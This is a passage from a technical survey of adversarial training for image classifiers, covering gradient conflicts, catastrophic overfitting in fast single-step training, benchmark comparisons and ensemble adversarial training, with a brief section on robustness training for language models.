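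The ImageNet attacks used at most 10 steps. *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) tested the published models with up to 1,000 steps. At the same perturbation budget, accuracy fell to 0.6% under a targeted attack and 0.1% under an untargeted one. The targeted attack produced its chosen class for 98.6% of images. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but told Engstrom and colleagues that the 27.9% came from different, unreleased models.

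Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around individual test images and found that logit pairing sometimes made the loss lower and bumpier close to the image. PGD needed more steps to get through this region but still succeeded. The network had become harder to attack with few steps without becoming more robust, which is a form of gradient masking.

They also criticised the training objective for including a loss on clean images and for using targeted attacks. They did not train networks without these features, so their experiment doesn't show whether either caused the failure. Too few attack steps during training is a more likely explanation. Xie and Yuille later trained on targeted examples at the same budget, but with 30 PGD steps, and even their network with clean images in every batch stayed far above 0.6% accuracy under a long attack.

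### When the two gradients conflict

A fixed weight can also work badly when the clean and adversarial losses have conflicting gradients. Joint training moves the network's parameters against the weighted average $\alpha g_c + (1-\alpha) g_a$, where $g_c$ and $g_a$ are the gradients of the clean and adversarial losses with respect to those parameters. If $g_c$ and $g_a$ point in very different directions, most of each cancels.

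Suppose a network has two parameters, and the gradients of its clean and adversarial losses are $g_c = (1, 0)$ and $g_a = (-0.8, 0.6)$. Both gradients have length 1, and the cosine of the angle between them is −0.8. A small step of size $s$ against a direction $g$ changes the clean loss by about $-s\, g_c \cdot g$ and the adversarial loss by about $-s\, g_a \cdot g$.

| Direction used for the update | Change in clean loss | Change in adversarial loss |
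|---|---|---|
| Clean gradient, (1, 0) | −1.0s | +0.8s |
| Adversarial gradient, (−0.8, 0.6) | +0.8s | −1.0s |
| Equal average, (0.1, 0.3) | −0.1s | −0.1s |
| Projected gradient, (0.8, 0.6) | −0.8s | +0.28s |

A step using the average gradient lowers each loss only a tenth as much as a step using that loss's own gradient. This is partly because the average is short, but even rescaled to length 1, it would lower each loss by only 0.32$s$. If the gradients were exact opposites, the average would be zero and training would stop. The longer gradient can also dominate the average. For example, doubling $g_a$ changes the equal average to (−0.3, 0.6), and a step using it raises the clean loss.

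Xue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, measured this conflict as the product of the two gradients' lengths and one minus their cosine. Using a linear approximation, they proved an upper bound that grows with the square of the perturbation budget. Their method replaces the weighted average with the projected gradient in the last row of the table. Let $\phi$ be the cosine of the angle between the gradients and $\gamma$ a chosen target for it. The update uses

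$$g_* = \begin{cases} g_a + k\, g_c, & \phi \le \gamma \\ g_c, & \phi > \gamma \end{cases} \qquad k = \frac{\|g_a\|_2\big(\gamma\sqrt{1-\phi^2} - \phi\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\big)}{\|g_c\|_2\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}}$$

When the gradients disagree, the rule adds just enough of the clean gradient to bring the cosine between $g_*$ and $g_c$ up to $\gamma$. In the example, $\gamma = 0.8$ gives $k = 1.6$ and $g_* = (0.8, 0.6)$. When the gradients already agree closely, the rule uses the clean gradient alone.

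With $\gamma = 0.8$, the update is therefore never more than 37 degrees from the clean gradient. Xue and colleagues intended this because they prioritized clean accuracy. But when the conflict is severe, with $\phi$ below −0.6 as in the example, the update still raises the adversarial loss.

The reported results nevertheless show large gains in both clean and PGD accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 8/255$, a ResNet-18 trained with $\gamma = 0.8$ had 86.6% clean accuracy and 74.4% accuracy under PGD. Joint training with equal weights and otherwise identical settings gave 82.4% and 47.0%. But the 74.4% figure isn't a credible measure of robustness. Increasing the attack's budget fourfold, to 32/255, lowered it only to 70.3%, although the attack could then change every pixel value by up to an eighth of its full range.

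In the 2024 version of the paper, AutoAttack reduced the same network's accuracy to 35.2%. The paper gives no AutoAttack result for the equally weighted baseline, so the experiment does not show that projection made the network more robust than averaging. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.9 increased clean accuracy to 90.1% and lowered accuracy under AutoAttack to 24.7%. The 2024 version also used Square Attack, which needs no gradients, to check for gradient masking. But an ordinarily trained network kept 70.3% accuracy under that attack, so the test was too weak to rule out gradient masking.

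### A negative weight for clean examples

*ExGrad* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead allows training to subtract the clean gradient. It combines the clean gradient, the adversarial gradient, and a third gradient from adversarial weight perturbation (AWP). AWP shifts the network's weights slightly in a harmful direction, computes the gradient on adversarial images, and then restores the weights.

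For every batch, ExGrad takes a small trial step along each gradient and measures how the margins of the adversarial examples change. The margin is the logit of the true class minus the largest other logit. The method undoes the trial steps and chooses the combination with the best predicted margins:

$$g = \beta_c\, g_c + \beta_a\, g_a + \beta_w\, g_w, \qquad \beta_c + \beta_a + \beta_w = 1, \qquad \|\beta\|_2 \le R$$

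The coefficients may be negative, and a larger $R$ allows more extreme combinations. At $R = 0.8$, the clean coefficient was negative for 58% of batches in the first epoch and for nearly all batches soon after. At $R = 1$, the average coefficients at the best point in training were −0.33, 0.60 and 0.73.

Training can still improve clean accuracy when the coefficient is negative, because the other two gradients also have a component along the clean gradient. In the last 50 epochs at $R = 0.8$, the complete update had a positive component along the clean gradient in every batch. At $R = 1.2$, that component was negative in 22% of batches.

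The table gives clean accuracy and then accuracy under AutoAttack for WideResNet-28-4. The perturbation budget was 8/255 on the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Dataset | Adversarial-only PGD | AWP | ExGrad, R = 0.8 | ExGrad, R = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83.0% / 49.1% | 82.6% / 51.1% | 83.8% / 51.3% | 81.2% / 50.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 53.7% / 24.4% | 54.0% / 25.8% | 57.8% / 27.5% | 54.3% / 27.6% |
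| ImageNet-100 | 75.9% / 44.8% | 73.0% / 43.2% | 73.5% / 45.4% | 71.2% / 45.6% |

Every method used the same training schedule and three random seeds, but Ye and colleagues chose the best epoch of each run by its PGD accuracy on the test set, which tends to raise all the scores. The improvement over AWP is clearest on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, the gain of 0.2 points under AutoAttack is smaller than the variation between runs. TRADES, from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2019), uses an explicit accuracy-robustness penalty. At its most robust setting, it reached 82.4% and 49.9% on CIFAR-10.

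To test whether subtracting the clean gradient itself helps, they fixed the clean coefficient and let the other two adapt. Lowering it from 0.1 to −0.2 raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 55.5% to 57.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 84.9% to 81.2%. They gave no AutoAttack results for this experiment, which is a serious gap because raising $R$ from 0.8 to 1.0 on CIFAR-10 improved PGD accuracy by 2.4 points but reduced AutoAttack accuracy. The evidence for subtracting the clean gradient is therefore weaker than the evidence for the whole method. ExGrad also takes 1.45 times as long per epoch as AWP.

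### A different balance for each image

A single weight treats all training images alike. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) looked for images that need less perturbation. On CIFAR-10, they selected images that a ResNet-18 classified correctly when clean but misclassified under a perturbation budget of 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual size. These images lie close to the boundary between classes.

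Reducing the perturbations on these boundary images to that smaller size, or to zero, hardly changed the network's final robustness, and a suitable perturbation size improved its clean accuracy. Reducing the perturbations on the other images severely damaged robustness. Wang and colleagues concluded that full-strength perturbations of boundary images mostly complicate the decision boundary without helping the network generalize to new images.

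Their method therefore gives boundary images a smaller, fixed perturbation. It also adds a consistency penalty. Training makes two altered versions of each image, for example by cropping and flipping, computes an adversarial example from each version, and blends the two adversarial examples. The penalty applies if the network's output for this blend differs from its outputs for the two unattacked versions, blended in the same proportions.

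Wang and colleagues reran the main baselines, so the ResNet-18 results below are comparable. Each cell gives clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack, averaged over three runs. Cons-AT is an earlier method that trains the model to give similar outputs on the adversarial examples from two altered versions of an image.

| Dataset | Adversarial-only PGD | Cons-AT | Robust Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
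| CIFAR-10 | 82.9% / 46.7% | 83.4% / 47.7% | 83.7% / 47.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.6% / 25.0% | 58.5% / 25.4% | 58.5% / 25.7% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 46.3% / 17.1% | 46.5% / 17.6% | 46.8% / 17.9% |

Both accuracies were higher than with adversarial-only training, by at most 2 points. The advantage over Cons-AT is at most 0.3 points, about the size of the variation between runs. A version built on a stronger existing method reached 82.8% and 51.7% on CIFAR-10 with a similar network, compared with 82.3% and 50.8% for the most robust competitor. Most of the competing figures in that comparison come from other papers, so differences in training could explain the gap.

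The projection method's ResNet-18 had 86.6% clean accuracy and 35.2% accuracy under AutoAttack. That is 3.7 points higher than the adversarial-only baseline on clean images and 11.5 points lower under attack. The two networks were trained in different setups, but that alone probably doesn't explain the gap under attack.

### Mixing two classifiers at test time

Another option is to train an ordinary classifier and a robust one separately and combine their output probabilities:

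$$p(x) = (1-w)\, p_{\mathrm{std}}(x) + w\, p_{\mathrm{rob}}(x)$$

When $w$ is above 0.5, the mixture can be correct even in the worst case, where an attack makes the ordinary classifier put all its probability on one wrong class. It is then correct if the robust classifier's probability for the true class exceeds its probability for every other class by more than $(1-w)/w$. For $w = 0.6$, the required lead is two thirds.

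Suppose that under attack the robust classifier gives the true class 0.85 and the class the attack pushes toward 0.10. The mixture gives them 0.51 and 0.46, so it is correct. Now suppose that on a clean image the robust classifier gives the true class 0.4 and a wrong class 0.5, while the ordinary classifier gives them 0.95 and 0.05. The mixture gives them 0.62 and 0.32, so the ordinary classifier corrects the mistake. Mixing therefore works well when the robust classifier is confident in its correct answers, even under attack, and unsure when it is wrong.

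Adaptive smoothing trains an additional network to choose $w$ for each image, whereas *MixedNUTS* (2024) needs no additional training. It transforms the robust classifier's logits with a nonlinear function, which widens the confidence gap between correct and incorrect answers while leaving accuracy almost unchanged. A search over candidate values sets the function's three parameters and the mixing weight.

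*MixedNUTS* reports 95.2% clean and 69.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.2% and 68.1% for adaptive smoothing. On CIFAR-100, its robust accuracy is higher than adaptive smoothing's (41.8% compared with 38.7%), but its clean accuracy is lower (83.1% compared with 85.2%). These comparisons are only approximate because the underlying classifiers differ. All these figures are far above those of the ResNet-18 networks, mainly because the mixtures start from some of the strongest published robust models and from ordinary classifiers pretrained on large datasets. The CIFAR mixtures have about 500 million parameters or more, and every prediction requires running both classifiers.

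### The same balance in language models

Developers face a similar choice when they train language models to resist prompts designed to extract harmful answers. A model trained only on such prompts can learn to refuse harmless requests too, so developers also train it on ordinary conversations, which take the place of clean images. *MixAT* (2025) rewords harmful prompts to make them more persuasive and perturbs their embeddings, the vectors that represent the text inside the model. It trains the model to refuse the resulting prompts and adds a separate loss on ordinary conversations, which helps keep the model useful.

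The main robustness measure in *MixAT* is the share of harmful prompts for which at least one of several attacks succeeds. This share was below 20%, compared with more than 50% for earlier defences. Training took about as long as with methods that only perturb embeddings, which need much less compute than searching for new adversarial prompts at every step.

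## Why training on single-step attacks can fail

Training on single-step attacks can produce a network that resists those attacks but almost no others, as happened with the ImageNet network of Kurakin and colleagues. In 2017, Tramèr and colleagues traced this kind of failure to the training objective.

### Two ways to lower the loss

Single-step training replaces the inner maximum of the min-max objective with the loss at one computed point, such as the FGSM example $x^{\mathrm{adv}}$:

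$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta, x^{\mathrm{adv}}, y)\big]$$

The parameters $\theta$ matter twice here. They determine the loss at the perturbed image, and they also determine the gradient that selects that image. Training can therefore lower the objective by making the network robust, so that no allowed perturbation raises the loss much:

$$L(\theta, x^{\mathrm{adv}}, y) \approx \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx 0$$

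Or it can make the gradient at the clean image a poor guide, so that the attack misses the damaging perturbations:

$$L(\theta, x^{\mathrm{adv}}, y) \ll \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Tramèr and colleagues called this outcome a degenerate minimum and compared it to reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on its formal objective through behaviour its designer did not intend.

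An example with one pixel shows the difference. Suppose an attack can change the pixel by at most 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, and the loss changes linearly between the values below.

| Network | Change of −8 | −1 | 0 (clean) | +1 | +8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 4.20 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Robust | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Degenerate | 4.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

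In the undefended and robust networks, the loss rises as the pixel gets darker, so the one-step attack moves to −8 and finds the maximum. In the degenerate network, the loss has a small kink around the clean value, where it rises as the pixel gets brighter. The attack follows that slope to +8, where the loss is 0.05, and misses the loss of 4.30 at −8.

On the single-step objective, the degenerate network has a loss of 0.05 and the robust one has a loss of 0.36. Adding clean examples doesn't change which network has the lower loss, because both have a clean loss of 0.20. With equal weights, the joint loss is 0.125 for the degenerate network and 0.28 for the robust one.

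### Measurements on Inception v3

Tramèr and colleagues looked for this effect in Kurakin and colleagues' adversarially trained Inception v3, and in an Inception ResNet v2 that they trained the same way. For 1,000 test images, they compared the loss reached by the one-step least-likely-class attack with the highest loss an iterative attack could find. The one-step attack reached an average of 19% of that highest loss on an ordinary Inception v3 and 7% on the adversarially trained one. For Inception ResNet v2, the average fell from 17% to 8% with adversarial training.

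The 19% and 7% figures must be ratios of attained loss to best loss, because Tramèr and colleagues treated the drop to 7% as a sign that the attack had become worse. Their wording, "within 19%" of the optimum, would normally mean reaching at least 81% of it. If the best loss for an image is 10, the one-step attack reaches 1.9 before adversarial training and 0.7 after it. The true ratios may be lower, since the iterative attack can also miss the maximum.

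Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so an attack can cause an error while reaching only a small part of the possible loss. This is how the attack could reach only 19% and still make the ordinary network misclassify 69.6% of images.

The average cosine similarity between the one-step and iterative perturbations also fell from 0.13 to 0.02, so their directions became almost unrelated. The gradient became less useful to an attacker even though its average length rose from 0.10 to 0.17, so a very flat loss around the images does not explain the change.

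### Two tests that exposed the failure

A white-box attack should do more damage than a transfer attack. Tramèr and colleagues tested this with the one-step least-likely-class attack on 10,000 test images, with $\varepsilon = 16$ on a scale of 256. As expected, the ordinary Inception v3 had a higher error rate under the white-box attack (69.6%) than under transfer attacks (at most 43.8%).

Adversarial training reversed the order of white-box and transferred attacks, so that transferred ones caused more errors. The trained Inception v3 had an error rate of 26.6% on white-box attacks and 36.3% on perturbations from an undefended Inception v4. Perturbations from each of the other three networks caused error rates above 35%. These results refuted Kurakin and colleagues' inference that resistance to one-step attacks would carry over to transferred ones. Training still gave some protection, since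 the same Inception v4 perturbations caused a 43.8% error rate in the ordinary Inception v3.

Perturbations computed on the trained network were also weaker against other targets. They caused a 31.1% error rate in the undefended Inception v4, compared with 39.2% for perturbations from the ordinary Inception v3. So the attack produced weaker perturbations when it used the trained network's gradients, and the network had not only learned to classify a particular kind of perturbed image correctly.

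The other test was a new attack that takes a random step before computing the gradient:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(u), \quad u \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I), \qquad x^{\mathrm{adv}} = x' + (\varepsilon - \alpha)\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'} L(\theta, x', y)\big)$$

Here $u$ is Gaussian noise and $\alpha < \varepsilon$ is the size of the random step. The version for the least-likely class uses that class as the label and subtracts the gradient term. Each version needs only one gradient.

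In the one-pixel example with $\alpha = 4$, a random step to −4 puts the attack beyond the kink, where following the slope leads to −8 and a loss of 4.30. A random step to +4 leads back to the clean value, with a loss of 0.20. The randomized attack therefore produces an average loss of 2.25, while the ordinary one-step attack always produces 0.05.

On ImageNet, Tramèr and colleagues set $\alpha$ to half the budget and compared error rates with those of an attack that takes two gradient steps:

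| Network | One step | Random step, then one step | Two gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Inception ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

The random step strengthened the attack on every network, but most on the trained Inception v3, where it raised the error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. Against that network, a random first step even worked better than a first step along the gradient, although the gradient was still better than random directions against the trained Inception ResNet v2.

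Training on the random-step attack, an obvious remedy, didn't work well. An MNIST network trained this way correctly classified more than 90% of random-step examples but only 18.0% of 20-step PGD examples. Tramèr and colleagues instead took some of the training perturbations from other, fixed models, whose gradients the network being trained cannot affect.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step training remained attractive because it is cheap. Methods that use it to approach the robustness of PGD training at lower cost are known as fast adversarial training. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, revived the idea with a different random start. They drew a starting perturbation $\eta$ uniformly from the whole budget, took a step of size $\alpha$, and clipped the result:

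$$\delta = \mathrm{Clip}_{\varepsilon}\big\{\eta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\big)\big\}$$

The table shows their CIFAR-10 results at $\varepsilon = 8/255$ against 50-step PGD with ten random restarts. All five runs used the same techniques to speed up training, such as half-precision arithmetic.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
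| One step of 8/255 from the clean image | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 |
| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 |

The two zeros result from a failure that Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. The network is fairly robust at first, then loses its resistance to PGD within about one epoch. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) traces a run in which this happened around epoch 23. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Before that, the average loss under PGD had never been more than 5% above the loss under FGSM. Single-step training had thus been moving toward the robust solution before it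 switched to the degenerate one.

### Why a random start helped

Wong and colleagues attributed the earlier failure of random-step training to a more restricted start and step size. In Tramèr and colleagues' attack with $\alpha = \varepsilon/2$, the random step and the gradient step are the same size, so at each pixel they either add up or cancel. About half the pixels move by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction of the gradient's sign and the others do not move, for an average of $0.5\varepsilon$. With Wong and colleagues' step of $1.25\varepsilon$, every pixel ends up between $0.25\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ in that direction, with an average of $0.86\varepsilon$. To a linear approximation, this raises the loss 1.7 times as much, so the network trains on stronger attacks. The comparison is loose, however, because the 18.0% result was for MNIST and the table is for CIFAR-10.

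Wong and colleagues thought that a random start worked because it made the perturbations more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by changing PGD training so that every pixel moved by exactly 8/255 up or down, as in FGSM. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so the pixel changes did not need to vary in size within the budget.

They proposed instead that the random start works by making perturbations shorter, which keeps them where the linear approximation is more accurate. For a start drawn from the whole budget, the root-mean-square change per pixel is

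$$\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}}$$

With $\varepsilon = 8$ and $\alpha = 10$, this length is 7.1 instead of 8. If length is what matters, FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no random start should do as well. It reached 45.4% accuracy under PGD, compared with 45.6% for FGSM with a random start and 36.4% for FGSM with a full step. All three runs stopped before any collapse.

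Shorter perturbations raise the budget at which training fails, but they don't prevent the failure. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, the random start raised the largest workable budget from 6/255 to 9/255, but robust accuracy was 0% at 10/255. The type of network also matters. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) trained three types of network with a random start at 8/255. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 42.5% for PreActResNet-18 and 0% for WideResNet-28. For ResNet-18, it averaged 14%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, because only some runs collapsed.

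### Gradient alignment

FGSM finds the exact worst case if the gradient is the same everywhere within the budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how close a network comes to this by comparing the gradient at each clean image with the gradient at a random point nearby:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\eta}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\big)\Big]$$

This quantity, called gradient alignment, is 1 if the loss is linear within the budget and about 0 if the gradients are unrelated. It fell sharply when their FGSM-trained network collapsed. Their method, GradAlign, adds a penalty of $\lambda(1 - \text{alignment})$ to the FGSM loss, where $\lambda$ is a weight.

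In the one-pixel example, the robust network has the same slope everywhere, so its alignment is 1 and its penalty is zero. The degenerate network's slope has the same sign as at the clean value for only one eighth of random points and the opposite sign for the rest, so its alignment is 1/8 − 7/8 = −0.75. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the penalty adds 0.35 to its attack loss of 0.05, for a total of 0.40. The robust network's total is still 0.36, which is now the lower of the two.

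GradAlign prevented collapse at budgets where the random start failed, but its penalty needs additional gradients and more memory. How well it works also depends on the dataset. Teymourian and colleagues tried five values of $\lambda$ on PathMNIST, a set of small images of tissue samples, and the best accuracy under 10-step PGD was 8.7%.

### What happens during the collapse

Pan recently tracked the collapse more closely by saving an FGSM-trained ResNet-18 every 100 batches. Between the last checkpoint before the collapse and the next one, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the directions of the training attack and PGD dropped from 0.82 to 0.00, much as on Inception v3. At a finer resolution, this cosine began to decline 200 to 300 batches before robustness did. Accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% during the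 collapse, so testing with that attack alone would have wrongly suggested that the model had become more robust.

Pan also kept a running average of the weights, and this average stayed robust throughout training. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69% to 77% of the robustness. Pan concluded that the weights drift because minimizing the loss does little to bring them back. The 7.5% figure may understate the change, because training used strong label smoothing. With ten classes, this smoothing raises the minimum loss to about 1.44, while uniform guesses give 2.30. If the measured loss included the smoothing, a 7.5% change would be a considerable part of the range between these two values.

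The remedy is to reset the weights to their running average whenever validation accuracy under 10-step PGD falls more than 8 points below its best value. Pan combined it with a training method that computes the classification loss on clean images and penalises differences between the logits of clean and adversarial images. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets, but none of the four runs with resets did, and their accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.5%.

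The reset has to happen before the average deteriorates. In one run, a threshold of 8 points led to a final accuracy of 50.6%, while a threshold of 10 triggered the reset an epoch later, when the average had already deteriorated, and the network ended at 7.9%. Resetting also failed to rescue plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts too. Pan acknowledges that four successful runs are compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 53%.

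### Adapting the step and the budget

Other recent methods are designed to keep the attack from overshooting the region where its gradient is informative. Teymourian and colleagues use the cosine between the gradient that produces the adversarial example and the gradient at the finished example. This adds almost no computation, because ordinary training already computes nearly all of both gradients. In one FGSM run, the cosine began to fall around batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly separated.

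Their training method, SORA, uses the same two gradients to choose the step size. Let $g$ be the gradient at the starting point, $p$ its sign, and $g'$ the gradient after the step. The ratio

$$v = \frac{p \cdot g'}{\|g\|_1}$$

is 1 if the slope along the step stays the same and smaller if it weakens. If the loss is quadratic, a step of size $\alpha$ that gives the ratio $v$ implies that the loss peaks at $\alpha/(1-v)$. SORA fixes the numerator at 0.02 on the 0-to-1 scale and limits the step to $2\varepsilon$:

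$$\alpha^* = \min\Big(2\varepsilon,\; \frac{0.02}{1-v}\Big)$$

The step is about 10/255 at $v = 0.5$ and about 5/255 at $v = 0$. For $v \ge 1$, SORA uses the maximum step. It avoids extra passes by taking $v$ from a running average over earlier batches. It then gives each pixel value its own random step between 0 and $\alpha^*$. It does not clip the result to $\varepsilon$, so training perturbations can be larger than those used in testing.

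On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, SORA reached 79.9% clean accuracy and 43.8% under AutoAttack with PreActResNet-18. Training on 10-step PGD reached 79.4% and 46.2%, but needed 11 forward and 11 backward passes per batch, while SORA needed two of each. N-FGSM, a 2022 method that adds noise larger than the budget before the gradient step and does not clip it, was about as robust as SORA, at 44.0%. SORA's step size stayed at its maximum for almost the whole run, so adapting it had little chance to help.

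On PathMNIST, where SORA kept adjusting its step, it reached 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, while N-FGSM reached 1.9%. Part of that gap comes from using the same settings on every dataset. With a smaller step, N-FGSM reached 37.1% under 10-step PGD on PathMNIST, not far below SORA's 45.6%. But that smaller step lowered N-FGSM's PGD accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48.7% to 39.8%. So SORA's main advantage is that it needs less tuning.

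A fixed budget can also be too large for some images. In *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divided each CIFAR-10 batch into four groups by the network's confidence and doubled the budget to 16/255 for one group at a time. Training could collapse when they doubled it for the least confident group, most of which the network already misclassified, but not when they doubled it for the most confident group.

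Their method therefore varies the budget between images. In a batch of 128, about eight of the images the model is least confident about get a budget of 4/255, about eight of those it is most confident about get 12/255, and the rest stay at 8/255. For misclassified images, the method also shifts the target label towards the true class and away from the most likely wrong one. A further penalty keeps the outputs similar before and after the gradient step.

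A ResNet-18 trained this way had 82.7% accuracy on clean examples and 59.3% under 50-step PGD. TDAT, the earlier single-step method it builds on, had 55.4% under the same attack. This four-point gain disappeared under AutoAttack, where the two scored 48.08% and 48.06%. Zhao and colleagues report that the newer method needed about a tenth of the computation of the multi-step methods they tested, the best of which reached 49.5% under AutoAttack.

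### Robustness and cost under one protocol

Differences in networks and training schedules make these results hard to compare. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, retrained more than twenty methods with the same settings, including averaged weights and label smoothing. The table gives CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18 at 8/255, and the AutoAttack results include the standard deviation over three runs.

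| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.2% | 37.3% ± 0.3 | 33 min |
| FGSM with a random start | 77.7% | 43.1% ± 5.3 | 32 min |
| N-FGSM | 78.6% | 47.8% ± 0.4 | 32 min |
| GradAlign | 79.4% | 48.0% ± 0.6 | 94 min |
| LIET | 80.7% | 50.0% ± 0.2 | 43 min |
| PGD, without averaged weights | 85.4% | 44.3% ± 0.1 | 116 min |
| PGD, with averaged weights | 82.4% | 50.5% ± 0.2 | 117 min |

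Plain FGSM doesn't score zero here because Pan and Yao kept the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy under PGD, which may predate a collapse. LIET, a 2025 method that removes label information from the starting perturbation, came within half a point of PGD training in just over a third of the time. Several single-step methods with averaged weights beat PGD training without them, so the last row is the fairer comparison.

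Pan's reset method matched that row's 50.5% in 63 minutes under the same protocol. On CIFAR-100, it reached 27.2%, compared with 26.9% for PGD with averaged weights. Stability on one dataset does not guarantee stability on another. NuAT, which penalises differences between the outputs on clean and adversarial images, scored 50.1% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 but 14.4% on CIFAR-100, about half the best methods' score.

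## Ensemble adversarial training

The fast methods above compute their perturbations on the network they are training, so training can still weaken the attack. In 2017, Tramèr and colleagues took some of the perturbations from other networks that were already trained and kept fixed. Training the new network cannot change the gradients of the fixed networks, so it can only lower the loss on their perturbations by making the new network classify the perturbed images better.

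Ensemble adversarial training uses an ensemble only during training. It produces a single network, which is deployed on its own, whereas the networks in a co-trained ensemble classify images together.

The method relies on transfer, since perturbations from a fixed network are useful only if they also raise the loss of the network in training. In the earlier one-pixel example, an attack computed on the undefended network darkens the pixel by 8, which gives the degenerate network a loss of 4.30 and the robust one 0.36. If half of the adversarial examples come from the undefended network and half from the network in training, the average adversarial loss is 2.18 for the degenerate network and still 0.36 for the robust one. The robust network would have the lower loss even if only 8% of the examples came from the undefended network.

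Iterative attacks were the known alternative, but they required much more computation. Another proposal was to train a second network to generate the perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues expected this to need careful tuning, since either network could overpower the other, leading to a similar degenerate solution.

### One training step

Training starts with one or more fixed classifiers and a new network. Each update on ImageNet then goes as follows.

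1. Draw a minibatch of 16 clean images.
2. Choose one source at random, either the network in training or one of the fixed networks.
3. Compute one-step least-likely-class perturbations on that source for half of the images, and replace those eight images with their adversarial versions.
4. Compute the loss of the network in training on all 16 images, and update only that network's parameters.

Training ran on 50 machines in parallel, as in Kurakin and colleagues' ImageNet training. When the adversarial examples come from $n$ sources, including the network being trained, that network generates $1/n$ of them.

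Later descriptions sometimes differ from this procedure. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) describes a version that computes an FGSM example of every image on each of three other classifiers and trains on all the resulting examples. The original uses one source of perturbations per batch and includes the network being trained among the sources it alternates between. The fixed sources can have the same architecture as that network.

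### Cost

The fixed networks never change, so one can compute their gradients for the whole training set in advance. One only needs to store the signs, which work for any perturbation budget. But they are exact only if the images stay the same, because cropping or distorting an image changes its gradient.

Take one forward and backward pass over a minibatch as the unit of cost. Ordinary training costs 1 per update, and one-step adversarial training on half the images costs about 1.5. With $n-1$ fixed networks and stored gradients, only one batch in $n$ needs the extra half pass, so the average cost is

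$$1 + \frac{1}{2n}$$

This is about 1.17 for three sources and 1.13 for four.

In their experiments, Tramèr and colleagues kept all the networks in memory instead of storing the gradients, so they reduced the minibatch from 32 images to 16. Training also took longer to converge. Inception v3 needed 280 passes through the training set, compared with 187 for one-step adversarial training. The researchers attributed the slower convergence to the harder adversarial examples and the smaller batches.

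Ensemble adversarial training runs longer, which can cancel the compute it saves per batch. One-step adversarial training for 187 passes takes as much compute as about 280 passes of ordinary training. Ensemble adversarial training for 280 passes takes as much as about 327 ordinary passes with three sources and stored gradients, and about 420 without stored gradients if all the networks need equal compute. Storing the gradients would have allowed larger batches, which might have shortened training.

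### Results on ImageNet

Tramèr and colleagues trained two versions of Inception v3 and one of Inception ResNet v2. They tested transfer with three networks not used in training, which were Inception v4, a 50-layer ResNet v1 and a 101-layer ResNet v2. They computed five kinds of attack on each of these held-out networks and on the three combined, for 20 transfer attacks. The five kinds were FGSM, its iterative version, PGD, and the one-step least-likely-class attack with and without a random first step.

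The table gives error rates. The attacks use $\varepsilon = 16$ on a scale of 256, and the last column shows the error rate for whichever of the 20 attacks caused the most errors.

| Network and training | Fixed sources | Clean | White-box, one step | Worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
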